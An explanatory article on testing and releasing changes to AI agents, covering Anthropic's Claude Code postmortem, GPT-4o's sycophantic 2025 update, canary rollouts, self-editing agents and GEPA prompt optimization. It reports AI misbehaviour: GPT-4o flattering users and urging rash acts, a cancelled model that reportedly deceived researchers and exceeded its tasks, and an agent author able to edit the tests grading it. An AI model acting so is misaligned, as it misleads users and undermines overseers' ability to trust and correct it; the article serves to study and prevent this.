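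Repeats are still useful for checking a surprising result. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, compared two agent configurations on five tasks, and one scored 0.054 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the lead came from a single task. When Jarmak ran everything three more times, the lead shrank to 0.0035 and the difference on that task disappeared.

Similar tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the real uncertainty was three times as large as the figure calculated by treating every question as independent. If the bank writes ten versions of the same lost-card case, they may provide little more information than one. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A team that sized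 its suite from such figures would actually need about three to six times as many tasks.

Teams can lower the cost by testing stable agents less. *AgentAssay* (2026) bases the number of test runs on how much an agent's behavior varies, and reports that stable agents need four to seven times fewer runs.

Choosing the right tasks can reduce the number needed even more. Suppose a tenth of the work needs long explanations, and an instruction to be brief lowers the success rate on those tasks from 70% to 40% without affecting the rest. The overall rate falls by 3 points, so a general suite with different tasks for each version needs 3,800 tasks to detect the drop. A suite of only the tasks that need long explanations needs about 40. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent have large effects, and says that mature agents may need larger and harder suites.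 A suite of 20 to 50 can also be enough for a mature agent if somebody has correctly guessed where the fault will be.

Small losses can also add up unnoticed. If a gate compares each new version only with the live one, ten edits that each lower the score by one point can all pass. Comparing every candidate with an older baseline as well would reveal the total ten-point loss, which is usually detectable even with 100 shared tasks.

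### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic announced several remedies in the postmortem, and each is suited to a different fault.

| Remedy | What it would probably have caught |
|---|---|
| A broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change | The length limit |
| Continued ablation of prompt lines | The length limit |
| Instructions for one model apply only to that model | The length limit's effect on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
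| Soak periods (waiting times before wider release) and gradual rollout for changes that could reduce intelligence | The lower default effort |
| More employees use the exact public version | Possibly the caching bug |
| Automated code review can read more repositories | The caching bug, with a good enough model |

More evaluations would have caught the length limit only if they had included the one that later showed the drop. InfoQ concludes that the original suite was too narrow. It may also have been too small, but Anthropic doesn't give its size. Restricting the line to Opus 4.7, the model it was written for, would have protected users of the other two models, but Opus 4.7 also dropped 3%.

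A soak period would have helped more with the effort setting than with the length limit. The length limit had already gone through weeks of internal use. Users noticed the effort change soon after release, so a small group could have complained before everyone else got it.

Employees using the public version might still have missed the caching bug, because the display experiment also suppressed it in most command-line sessions of external versions. A regression test is more dependable. In its example for the insurer, Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for an incident write a test for it and keep it in the suite permanently. For this bug, the test could resume a session after a simulated pause, continue for several turns, and check that the earlier reasoning remains.

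Anthropic also ran its automated reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it covers a single incident and Anthropic doesn't report how many false warnings the reviewer produced. Opus 4.7 also came out three weeks after the bug, so a team using the best public model at the time would probably have missed it.

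In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic's Cat Wu explained that the team now collects the code changes behind such incidents and checks that each new version of the reviewer still catches them. When Willison asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt edit improved the product, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence".

### Who chooses what to test

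An evaluation gate runs the same way no matter who wrote the change. This is useful at Anthropic, where Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The team lets the automated reviewer approve changes to less critical parts of the product without a human, but a human code owner must approve every edit to the system prompt.

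Teams also have to choose which behaviors to test. Claude Code's first evaluations covered narrow behaviors such as concision and file edits, and later ones covered over-engineering. A length limit would score well on a test of concision alone. Anthropic advises teams to test both when a behavior should occur and when it shouldn't, which it learned while deciding when Claude should search the web. Tests that only check whether the agent searches when it should can produce one that searches for almost everything. For reply length, the suite would need some tasks where a short answer is best and others where the agent has to explain its work.

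Success rates on coding tasks also leave out things users care about. Wu said, for example, that people dislike it when the agent tells them to go to sleep, or when it finishes two of five parts and asks whether to continue. The team ranks complaints like these and writes evaluations for them one by one. An agent could sort the complaints and draft the tests, and Anthropic already encourages product managers and salespeople to write test tasks with Claude Code's help. But a person still has to decide which behavior is a fault, because a program could just as easily classify a reminder to sleep as good service.

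The insurer's gate only partly protects its tests from the author. It copies them before the agent starts, so the agent can't alter them during a run, but it copies them from the proposed change rather than the approved version of the repository. If an author edits both CLAUDE.md and a test, the gate grades the change with the edited test. A human reviewer may notice this in the list of changes. When the author is an agent, it would be safer to load the tests from the approved version and require a separate approval for any change to them. The team should also keep some tasks that a prompt optimizer never sees, because an optimizer tries many versions of a prompt, and one may pass the tasks it does see by luck.

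## GPT-4o in April 2025: a bad update that passed its user test

A year before Claude Code's length limit passed Anthropic's pre-release tests, a faulty OpenAI update had passed a trial with real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

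This update changed the model's weights through new training, not its prompt, so a team that builds agents would treat it as a new model snapshot. But OpenAI followed the same release steps as for a prompt: offline tests, a trial with a few users, a wider rollout and a rollback. The trial missed the problem because it measured the wrong things, and it would also have missed a prompt edit that made the model just as flattering.

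### Improvements that combined badly

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. Developers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model. During training, the model writes replies, and several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

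The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while newer signals give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total depends on how much weight the main signal has:

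| Weight of the main signal | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each take ten percentage points of weight from the main signal, training still favors the candid reply with either change alone, but favors the flattering one with both. Separate tests of the two changes would find nothing wrong, so the team has to test the combined model for flattery.

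OpenAI did test the combined model, in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in use | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
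| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |

An A/B test gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. None of the four checks specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The expert testers didn't identify it either, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against the testers' vague unease, and it decided to launch.

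The rollout finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

A prompt patch like this is a useful stopgap when a team can't replace the model quickly. But it creates an untested combination of prompt and model, and leaving the patch in place when the old model returns creates another. A patch that tells a flattering model to be blunter could make a balanced model rude, so the team should remove it as part of the rollback.

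### Why the ratings misled OpenAI

OpenAI probably had enough users in its test, since even 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been 500,000 people. But the test measured what users liked in the moment, and OpenAI notes that such feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies. If ChatGPT calls a user's rash plan brave, the user may well click thumbs-up and regret the plan a month later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, OpenAI concedes that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

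The A/B test also included thumbs-up ratings among its measurements, and these had just become a reward signal in training. Training on a measurement tends to raise it whether or not the replies improve, so good ratings were weak evidence of better replies. A team that tunes a prompt on customer ratings would likewise need another measurement to decide whether to release it.

Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Suppose approval rises from 80% to 82% in 99% of conversations and falls from 80% to 40% in the other 1%. Overall approval still rises to 81.6%. The bank from the earlier examples could avoid missing this harm by looking separately at the conversations where bad advice does the most damage, such as those with customers in debt.

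Testers can measure sycophancy directly by asking each factual question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and counting how often the answer changes to match. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. But PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was still working to make ChatGPT disagree with users when it has good reason to.

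### When testers can block a launch

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's report, Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. OpenAI came to a similar conclusion. It promised to approve the model's behavior explicitly before each launch and to block launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems. Previously, it had mostly used its evaluations of hallucination and deception to track progress. Qualitative concerns can now also block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good.

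Such a veto also stops good releases. Suppose 5% of updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to four bad ones and 19 good ones, so a strict veto would block nearly five good updates for each bad one. Real testers may do much better or worse, and the GPT-4o incident doesn't show how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine.

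Acting on an objection does less harm if the team delays the release instead of canceling it. The team could ask the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them, write evaluations for that behavior, and then decide whether to release. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch, which would give it more opinions than a few experts can provide.

OpenAI has since reportedly canceled a model because of its behavior. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar report in The New York Times. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major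 improvement, especially on tasks without human help, so it gave up a lot by canceling. The case was also clearer than the one in 2025 because the tests had found specific misconduct.

### Canaries, A/B tests and shadow runs

A team can test a new version of an agent on live traffic in three ways, which answer different questions.

| Method | Who gets the new version | Question | Who or what usually decides |
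|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | A small share of customers, which grows in stages | Is it safe to release more widely? | An automatic alarm or a person on call |
| A/B test | A fixed share of customers, often half | Which version is better? | The product team, after a planned number of sessions |
| Shadow run | Nobody | What would it do with real requests? | Reviewers or a model that acts as a judge |

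AWS notes that canaries and A/B tests can use the same traffic-splitting system. AWS recommends starting new agent behavior at 5–10% of traffic, measuring each version separately, and testing for statistical significance before deciding.

A program can split the traffic by turning each customer's ID into a number from 0 to 99 and sending customers with numbers 0 to 4 to the new version. The same ID always gives the same number, so a conversation stays on one version. If the program chose at random for every message, version 7 might promise a refund and version 6 might answer the next message. With the promise in its input, version 6 would either repeat it or contradict it, and the customer's complaint might count against the wrong version.

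Splitting by customer is also better than splitting by conversation if the agent has a memory, because otherwise notes written by one version would influence the other. OpenAI has seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Keeping each customer on one version for weeks also lets the team measure slow effects, such as whether customers come back with the same problem. However, repeat visits by one customer provide less information than visits by different customers, so the test needs more sessions.

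A shadow agent needs simulated versions of any tools that send mail or move money, or it would repeat the live agent's actions. Each simulated tool records the call and returns a plausible confirmation. The shadow agent can still read real data.

The simulator also has to reflect the actions it has confirmed in everything the agent reads later. Suppose the shadow agent refunds $40 and then checks the account. The bank's real records show no refund, so unless the simulator adds it, the agent may treat the payment as failed and send it again.

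Shadow conversations also diverge from the real ones. If the new version asks which card is missing but the live version asks for an address, the customer's next message doesn't answer the new version's question. To avoid this, a team can give the new version the real conversation up to each turn and compare only its next step, or have a simulated customer continue from the point where the versions differ.

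A canary uses real tools, so a rollback won't undo its mistakes. As paddo points out, the team can only correct a wrong payment with another transaction, and has to write the code for that in advance. The bank could limit the size of refunds during a canary, but then it would learn nothing about how the new version handles large ones.

### How long a canary takes to find a rare harm

Suppose the bank's agent handles 100,000 sessions a day and encourages a customer to send money to a likely scammer in 0.2% of them. A new, more agreeable version does this in 0.3% of sessions. The canary gets 5% of the traffic, or 5,000 sessions a day, and the other 95% serves as the comparison.

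The earlier canary formula assumed two groups of equal size. If the comparison group is *r* times as large as the canary, the number of canary sessions is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*r*] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *p*₁ = 0.002, *p*₂ = 0.003 and *r* = 95 ÷ 5 = 19,

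*n* = 7.85 × [0.003 × 0.997 + 0.002 × 0.998/19] ÷ 0.001² ≈ 24,300.

At 5,000 sessions a day, that takes almost five days. A comparison group of only 5,000 a day would make it nearly eight.

A larger canary is faster, but it doesn't harm many more people before the bank has enough data:

| Share on the new version | Canary sessions needed | Time needed | Extra harmful sessions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
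| 1% | 23,600 | 24 days | 24 |
| 5% | 24,300 | 5 days | 24 |
| 20% | 27,400 | 33 hours | 27 |
| 50% | 39,100 | 19 hours | 39 |

Detecting a rare harm takes a certain number of sessions on the new version, and spreading them over more days protects few people. Small canaries are more useful for severe faults. If a version fails in 20% of sessions and the alarm takes ten minutes, about 70 customers are affected with a 50% canary, compared with one or two with a 1% canary. It makes sense to start small, rule out severe faults within hours, and then widen the canary to look for rare ones.

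The team also has to wait long enough at each stage. According to paddo, the web-hosting company Vercel rolls out to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. With the bank's traffic, the first stage would have about a 9% chance of detecting the scam problem. All four stages together would have about a 70% chance, but by then half of the customers would already have the new version. The four stages take one day, which is too short to catch a fault that only shows up in complaints three weeks later.

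These times assume that the bank can recognize harmful sessions perfectly. Suppose instead that a model judges the sessions, catching 90% of harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. False flags would then outnumber real cases by more than three to one, and the 5% canary would need about 130,000 sessions instead of 24,300, or 26 days instead of five.

Staff could read the flagged sessions and discard those the judge flagged by mistake, which would shorten the test back to between five and six days. But the judge would flag nearly 1,200 sessions a day, most of them in the large comparison group. If the comparison group were the same size as the canary, staff would read about 120 a day, but the test would take nine days.

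Checking the results every day also makes false alarms more likely. If the team runs a 5% significance test on each of five days and acts on the first positive result, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 14%. This is acceptable when the alarm only pauses a canary. In an A/B test, a false positive can lead the team to adopt a version that isn't better, so the team should fix the number of sessions in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks.

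### Automatic rollback in ordinary software

For ordinary software, rollbacks are often automatic. a1engineering's *Highlights from Stripe's annual 2023 letter* describes how the payments company Stripe releases new code to a single machine, then to 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of traffic. The system checks each rollout against 55,000 metrics. If anything looks abnormal, it removes the machines with the new code and sends their traffic to machines running an older version known to work.

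An agent team can copy the stages more easily than the number of metrics. With 55,000 independent metrics and a 5% false alarm rate for each, a harmless release would trigger 2,750 alarms. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% would require a much stricter limit for each metric, and the bank's canary would then take about 20 days to detect the scam problem instead of five. Strict limits work for crashes, which change a metric a lot. To detect slight changes in behavior, the team should choose a few important harms in advance and test for those separately.

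According to Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, Amazon's release system also monitors the services that the new code depends on and those that depend on it, because a new version can overload them. For a support agent, these would include the human support desk. A version that hands over too many conversations can look fine in its own metrics while customers wait longer for a person.

The workplace messaging company Slack automated its rollbacks in steps. Slack's *Deploy Safety* says the company spent one quarter building automatic monitoring for its main backend, and another on automatic alerts with manual rollbacks to confirm that the alerts matched real effects on customers. It invested in automation only after that. sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Deploy Safety* (2025) quotes Slack as seeing a "dramatic improvement in results" once automatic rollbacks were in place.

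The same order would suit an agent team, since an alarm based on a model's judgment will probably be wrong more often than one based on crashes. The team could first have the alarm notify a person and record how often that person agrees with it, then let it act automatically if it proves reliable.

Slack aimed to detect and fix problems within 10 minutes automatically or 20 minutes manually, and to detect them before a change reached 10% of its servers. OpenAI recognized the sycophancy only after everyone had the update. A slow behavioral measurement can't meet the 10-minute target, but it can meet the 10% target if the rollout pauses below 10% until the results are in. Slow rollouts are not unusual. Amazon takes most of a week to release a change everywhere, according to paddo.

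Some companies also rely on a change's author during its release. In *The safety of speed*, Intercom, a customer-service software company, says it ships code 180 times a day and expects engineers to watch their own changes go live, ready to roll them back. When a program writes the change, the team has to assign this job to someone else. The program could monitor the metrics, but it may not check for kinds of harm it didn't account for when it wrote the change.

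### Changes that arrive before the verdict

Vercel's chief executive said in June 2026 that the company handled about six million deployments a day and that coding agents triggered more than half of them, up from under 3% six months earlier. These deployments include previews that never reach customers, so the figures are weak evidence about changes to live products. Canaries matter more when fewer people read the changes, and paddo also cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers in which code changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

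Suppose the bank's agent edits its own instructions once a day. The canary needs five days to detect the scam problem, but each version runs for only one. With 5,000 sessions, the chance of detecting the problem is about 25%. The next edit may then add another fault or hide the first.

More canary traffic helps only a little. If the bank splits half of its customers between two new versions, each version needs about 31,000 sessions, which takes a day and a quarter. Half of the customers are then always on an unproven version, and the bank still finishes testing fewer than two versions a day. That is far too few for an agent that makes 20 edits a day.

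The bank could collect the edits and release them together once the previous canary has finished. Five days of work would produce a batch of 100 edits. If the canary fails, the bank can reject the whole batch, but finding the harmful edit by testing half of the remaining edits each time could take seven more canaries, or about five weeks. Offline tests would be faster if they can reproduce the fault. As with GPT-4o, the fault may also come from a combination of edits that are harmless separately.

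Alternatively, the bank could test self-editing as a whole instead of testing each version. It would keep 5% of its customers on a fixed baseline, let the agent edit itself for the rest, and compare the two groups continuously. If self-editing raised the harmful outcome from 0.2% to 0.3%, the bank would have an 80% chance of detecting it after about three and a half days. But 95% of customers would be exposed in the meantime, which would lead to about 320 extra harmful sessions, compared with 24 in the 5% canary. The bank also couldn't tell from the comparison which edit was at fault, so it would have to return everyone to the baseline.

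The bank could therefore treat edits differently according to the damage they can do. The agent could freely change how it searches help articles, because a mistake there is usually minor and shows up quickly. An edit that affects refunds or advice about payments would wait for a full canary, and the agent would have no control over how long the canary runs or what it measures.

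## GEPA and other prompt optimizers: versions written by a search algorithm

Prompt optimizers such as GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which MLflow uses for automatic prompt optimization, can write dozens of versions in an afternoon. A canary release that takes five days can test only about six versions a month. The optimizer chooses a version by comparing scores on test tasks, and the chosen version's score tends to overstate its quality.

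### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a search in which a language model reads what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. For the bank's card agent, it would work like this:

1. The bank supplies the live prompt, a set of training tasks, a separate set of validation tasks, and a budget of runs. It also supplies a scoring function that returns a number and a comment in words. GEPA scores the live prompt on every validation task and puts it in a pool of candidates.
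2. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and runs the agent on three training tasks. It saves the full trace, including the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their results.
3. A second model, the reflection model, reads the prompt, traces, scores and comments. Suppose a customer has two cards and the agent gave the delivery date of the wrong one. The reflection model diagnoses the mistake and writes a new prompt that tells the agent to ask which card is missing.
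4. The agent repeats the three tasks with the new prompt. If the score doesn't improve, GEPA discards the prompt.
5. If the score does improve, GEPA runs the new prompt on every validation task and adds it to the pool, with a record of its parent.
6. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out, then returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA doesn't always build on the candidate with the best average. It looks for candidates that are best on at least one validation task. With invented scores, the pool might look like this:

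| Candidate | Lost card | Two cards | Wrong address | Angry customer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.63 |

A leads on three tasks and B on one, so GEPA picks A three times out of four and B once. It never picks C, which has a better average than B but leads on nothing. B may contain a useful rule that A lacks about customers with two cards. In a test on four benchmarks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the search always built on the best candidate.

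GEPA grew out of work on DSPy, an open-source framework in which programmers declare the inputs and outputs of each model call and an optimizer writes the prompt. MIPROv2, an earlier DSPy optimizer, drafts a fixed set of instructions and worked examples, then searches for the combination that scores best. MIPROv2 relies mostly on the scores, whereas GEPA also uses the reasons for each failure.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the methods on six benchmarks, which cover looking up facts across documents, following instructions, protecting private data and solving math problems. These are average scores on separate test tasks:

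| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, which trains the model's weights | 48.9 | Not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per benchmark, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. GRPO scored higher on a set of competition math problems, 38% against 32%. GEPA's experiments with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total.

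Both models are now old, but GEPA has also helped a newer one. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used it to optimize the two prompts of a research agent that runs on GPT-5.4. The agent's score for correct, well-cited answers rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about topics not used in the optimization. The scoring function's comments seem to matter, because when it returned only a number, optimization lowered the score on unseen topics by an average of 0.021, though this result comes from only two runs.

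### Results from companies

Databricks' *Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization* tested GEPA on extracting data from business documents, some more than 100 pages long. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gained 4.3 points, which put it 2.2 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at about one ninetieth of the serving cost.

The 90-fold saving is the price difference between the two models, which existed before the prompts were optimized. The optimized prompts were longer and slightly raised serving costs. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 6.4 points from its own optimized prompt, which put it back in the lead. In practice, a better prompt made a much cheaper model good enough to replace an expensive one. A GEPA run took two to three hours, compared with about one hour for MIPROv2. Databricks helped develop GEPA and sells it as part of a product.

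Decagon's *Optimizing GEPA for production* reports that 20 to 100 examples worked best and that 500 made the results worse. Small reflection models failed.

GEPA can also write skills. GEPA's *Automatically Learning Skills for Coding Agents* (2026) describes gskill, which generates about 300 programming tasks from a code repository and uses them to write a skill file for that repository. On the Bleve repository, the skill file raised a simple GPT-5-mini agent's solve rate on the test tasks from 24% to 93%. The same file raised the solve rate of Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 from 79.3% to 98.3% and cut its average time per task from 173 to 142 seconds.

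The opening of the same post gives Haiku's final score as 100%. The percentages fit a test of 58 tasks, so the two figures differ by one task (57 or 58 solved, up from 46). A larger limitation is that a program generated both the training and test tasks from the same repository. GEPA's developers say the tasks are fairly simple and some of the learned advice suits this kind of task better than programming in general.

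*Self-Evolving Agents in Practice* (2026), a recipe in OpenAI's cookbook of worked examples for developers, describes how agents can improve their own prompts. Graders score the agent's output, and the loop rewrites the prompt if the score is below 0.85. After three failed attempts, it hands the problem to a person. The recipe is a design for others to copy, so it doesn't show how well such a loop works in a product. Repeated attempts also make it easier for a prompt to pass by luck.

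### The best of 50 equal prompts

Suppose an optimizer writes 50 prompts for the bank, and each would solve 70% of all possible tasks. The bank scores each one on 200 tasks. The standard error of a score is

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200) = 3.2 percentage points.

On average, the highest of 50 independent scores is about 2.25 standard errors above the true value. The winner therefore appears to solve about 77% of tasks, a gain of 7 points, even though it is no better than the others.

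This calculation overstates the problem somewhat, because all 50 prompts are scored on the same tasks. An easy set raises every score without giving any prompt an advantage. If any two of the prompts get different results on 15% of the tasks, as in the earlier gate example, the winner's lead from luck is about 4.4 points.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so the winner's lead is usually part skill and part luck. If *s* is the standard deviation of the prompts' true success rates and *e* is the standard error of a score, then with independent errors the real share of the winner's lead is about

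*s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²).

With *s* = 2 points and *e* = 3.2 points, only 28% of the lead is real. The best of 50 prompts appears 8.6 points better than average but is 2.4 points better. Choosing it is still sensible, but the bank should expect a smaller gain than the optimizer reports.

Hu and Tang (2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*) measured this effect in GEPA by also scoring its prompts on 600 tasks that the search never used. Each task was to sort a question by type (TREC) or a bank customer's question by subject (Banking77).

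| Benchmark | Starting prompt | Validation tasks | Reported gain, points | Real gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Simple | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | Simple | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| TREC | Already optimized | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77 | Already optimized | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| TREC | Already optimized | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Banking77 | Already optimized | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The rows for already optimized prompts most resemble production use, where a team usually starts from a prompt that works. Few improvements are left to find in these prompts, so most of the reported gain is due to chance.

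Lumer and colleagues found a smaller gap. Their agent gained 0.202 on GEPA's 24 validation tasks and 0.079 on the 500 unseen ones. The gain on unseen tasks was positive in all three main optimization runs, so GEPA did improve the agent, but a team relying only on the validation score would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6.

### How a nightly pipeline wears out its held-out set

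The remedy is to score the winning prompt on held-out tasks that weren't used to choose it. Its earlier luck doesn't carry over to these tasks, so the new score is correct on average. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this is necessary even though the model hasn't trained on the tasks, because choosing a prompt by its score is enough to bias that score.

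The held-out tasks should also cover different cases from the training tasks. Lumer and colleagues did this by putting all questions about one topic into the same set. The agent's gain was 0.079 on the held-out topics, compared with 0.112 on new questions about training topics. If the bank has ten versions of one lost-card case, all ten should go into the same set.

A held-out set works fully only once. Suppose the bank runs its optimizer every night and releases the winner if it beats the live version's score on the same 200 held-out tasks. If none of the winners is really better, the pipeline simply keeps the luckiest prompt so far. Under the same assumptions as before, the live version's held-out score becomes more and more inflated:

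| Nights | Average inflation of the live version's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 points |
| 7 | 4.6 points |
| 30 | 6.7 points |
| 49 | 7.3 points |

After 49 nights, 50 prompts have been compared on the held-out set, and its scores are as misleading as the optimizer's own scores were on the first night, even if nobody has read the held-out tasks or trained on them.

Hu and Tang observed score inflation in simpler loops that reused one set of tasks. After 11 to 20 rounds, the score was inflated by 13.6 points with 16 tasks, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

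The bank could run the optimizer nightly but score only one finalist a month on new held-out tasks. That would be cheaper than labeling 200 new conversations every night, which adds up to 6,000 a month. After each monthly test, it can add the used tasks to the training set. Simulated conversations like Nubank's are another source of new tasks.

Even a small set of unused tasks helps. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and current prompts on 64 such tasks, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared and the typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still too large for judging a small improvement, so a few hundred tasks are needed for that.

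Hu and Tang tried several rules in their own loops that accept a new prompt only after a statistical test, and none did reliably better than accepting every apparent improvement. One rule lost most of the available gain on TREC because it rejected too many good prompts. Adding validation tasks didn't increase GEPA's real gain either, because scoring each candidate then used more of the budget. With the same budget, GEPA collected 91 candidates with 16 validation tasks and only nine with 256. A team can therefore let the optimizer search with a small, noisy validation set, as long as the team uses a separate test to decide what to release.

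### What the registry should record

An optimizer's output enters a prompt registry as an ordinary new version. MLflow already stores some of its history in a separate run. A complete record for the bank's version 8 would contain these fields:

| Field | Why the bank needs it |
|---|---|
| Parent version | Shows what the optimizer started from, and which later edits it never saw |
| Optimizer, its version and settings | A new release of the optimizer may search differently |
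| Snapshots of the task model and the reflection model | The prompt suits the first and comes from the second |
| Random seed | Repeats the same random choices in another run |
| IDs of the training and validation tasks | Keeps these tasks out of later held-out sets |
| Scoring function, including any judge's prompt | Defines what the optimizer treated as good |
| Every candidate, with its parent and score | Shows how many attempts the winner had to beat |
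| Held-out result, and how often the set had been used | Shows how far to trust the result |
| The person responsible, and the agent that started the run, if any | Someone has to answer for the release |

A team already has to specify most of these fields to start a run, so saving them takes no extra work. GEPA's main function takes the starting prompt, both sets of tasks, both models and the budget as inputs. The last field matters because GEPA also comes as a skill, so coding agents such as Claude Code can run the optimizer themselves.

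The seed alone can't recreate a prompt, because the models' answers vary between runs. The registry therefore has to store the full text.

Lumer and colleagues published the history of their search, which is a good model for the candidate list:

| Candidate | Parent | Runs so far | Validation score | Words in the two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0.672 | 1,069 |
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 0.725 | 1,754 |
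| 2 | 1 | 90 | 0.795 | 2,535 |
| 3 | 2 | 120 | 0.867 | 3,068 |
| 4 | 2 | 156 | 0.874 | 3,611 |
| 5 | 4 | 186 | 0.805 | 4,039 |
| 6 | 4 | 216 | 0.840 | 4,336 |

GEPA returned candidate 4, which scored 0.007 higher than candidate 3, but a gap that small on 24 tasks is weak evidence that candidate 4 is better. A reviewer with this history could ask for a held-out test of candidate 3, which is 543 words shorter. If the registry kept only the winner, the reviewer wouldn't know about the shorter candidate.

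An optimizer may also change several prompts together, as GEPA did here. The example code in Databricks' *Multi prompt optimization* loads an agent's planning and answering prompts by version number. The winning prompts should go live in one release bundle.

### What a reviewer can find in 3,600 words

In Lumer and colleagues' study, nearly half of the text in the winning prompts consisted of training questions with their answers and sources, which the reflection model had copied in under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts". GEPA's standard instructions may encourage this, since they tell the reflection model to include "all niche and domain specific factual information" about the task.

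The copied answers didn't help, and some were wrong. On the 24 questions the agent had trained on, the new prompts gained only 0.090, about as much as on unseen topics.

A reviewer would notice such a list at once, but it did not show up in the scores. At the bank, an optimizer could copy a customer's name from a training conversation into the prompt, or a card fee that later changes. A program can catch some of this by searching the new prompt for phrases from the training tasks. A person still has to check for new promises, missing warnings and rules that conflict with the bank's policy.

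It is much harder to tell by reading which lines help. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes an optimizer that added incorrect instructions to a prompt and improved its score. Harmless-looking text can also lower a score. Agrawal and colleagues had GEPA search for additions that would do this without contradicting the task. GEPA found a prompt with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins that reduced GPT-5 Mini's score on competition math from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

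Prompts may also become harder to understand with each rewrite. *Self-Tuning Context*, a blog post that argues for letting agents improve their own instructions, includes criticism its author requested from Claude. One objection is that after 50 rewrites, a skill file becomes a pile of rules without the reasons behind them, and some rules may stop being true when the code changes.

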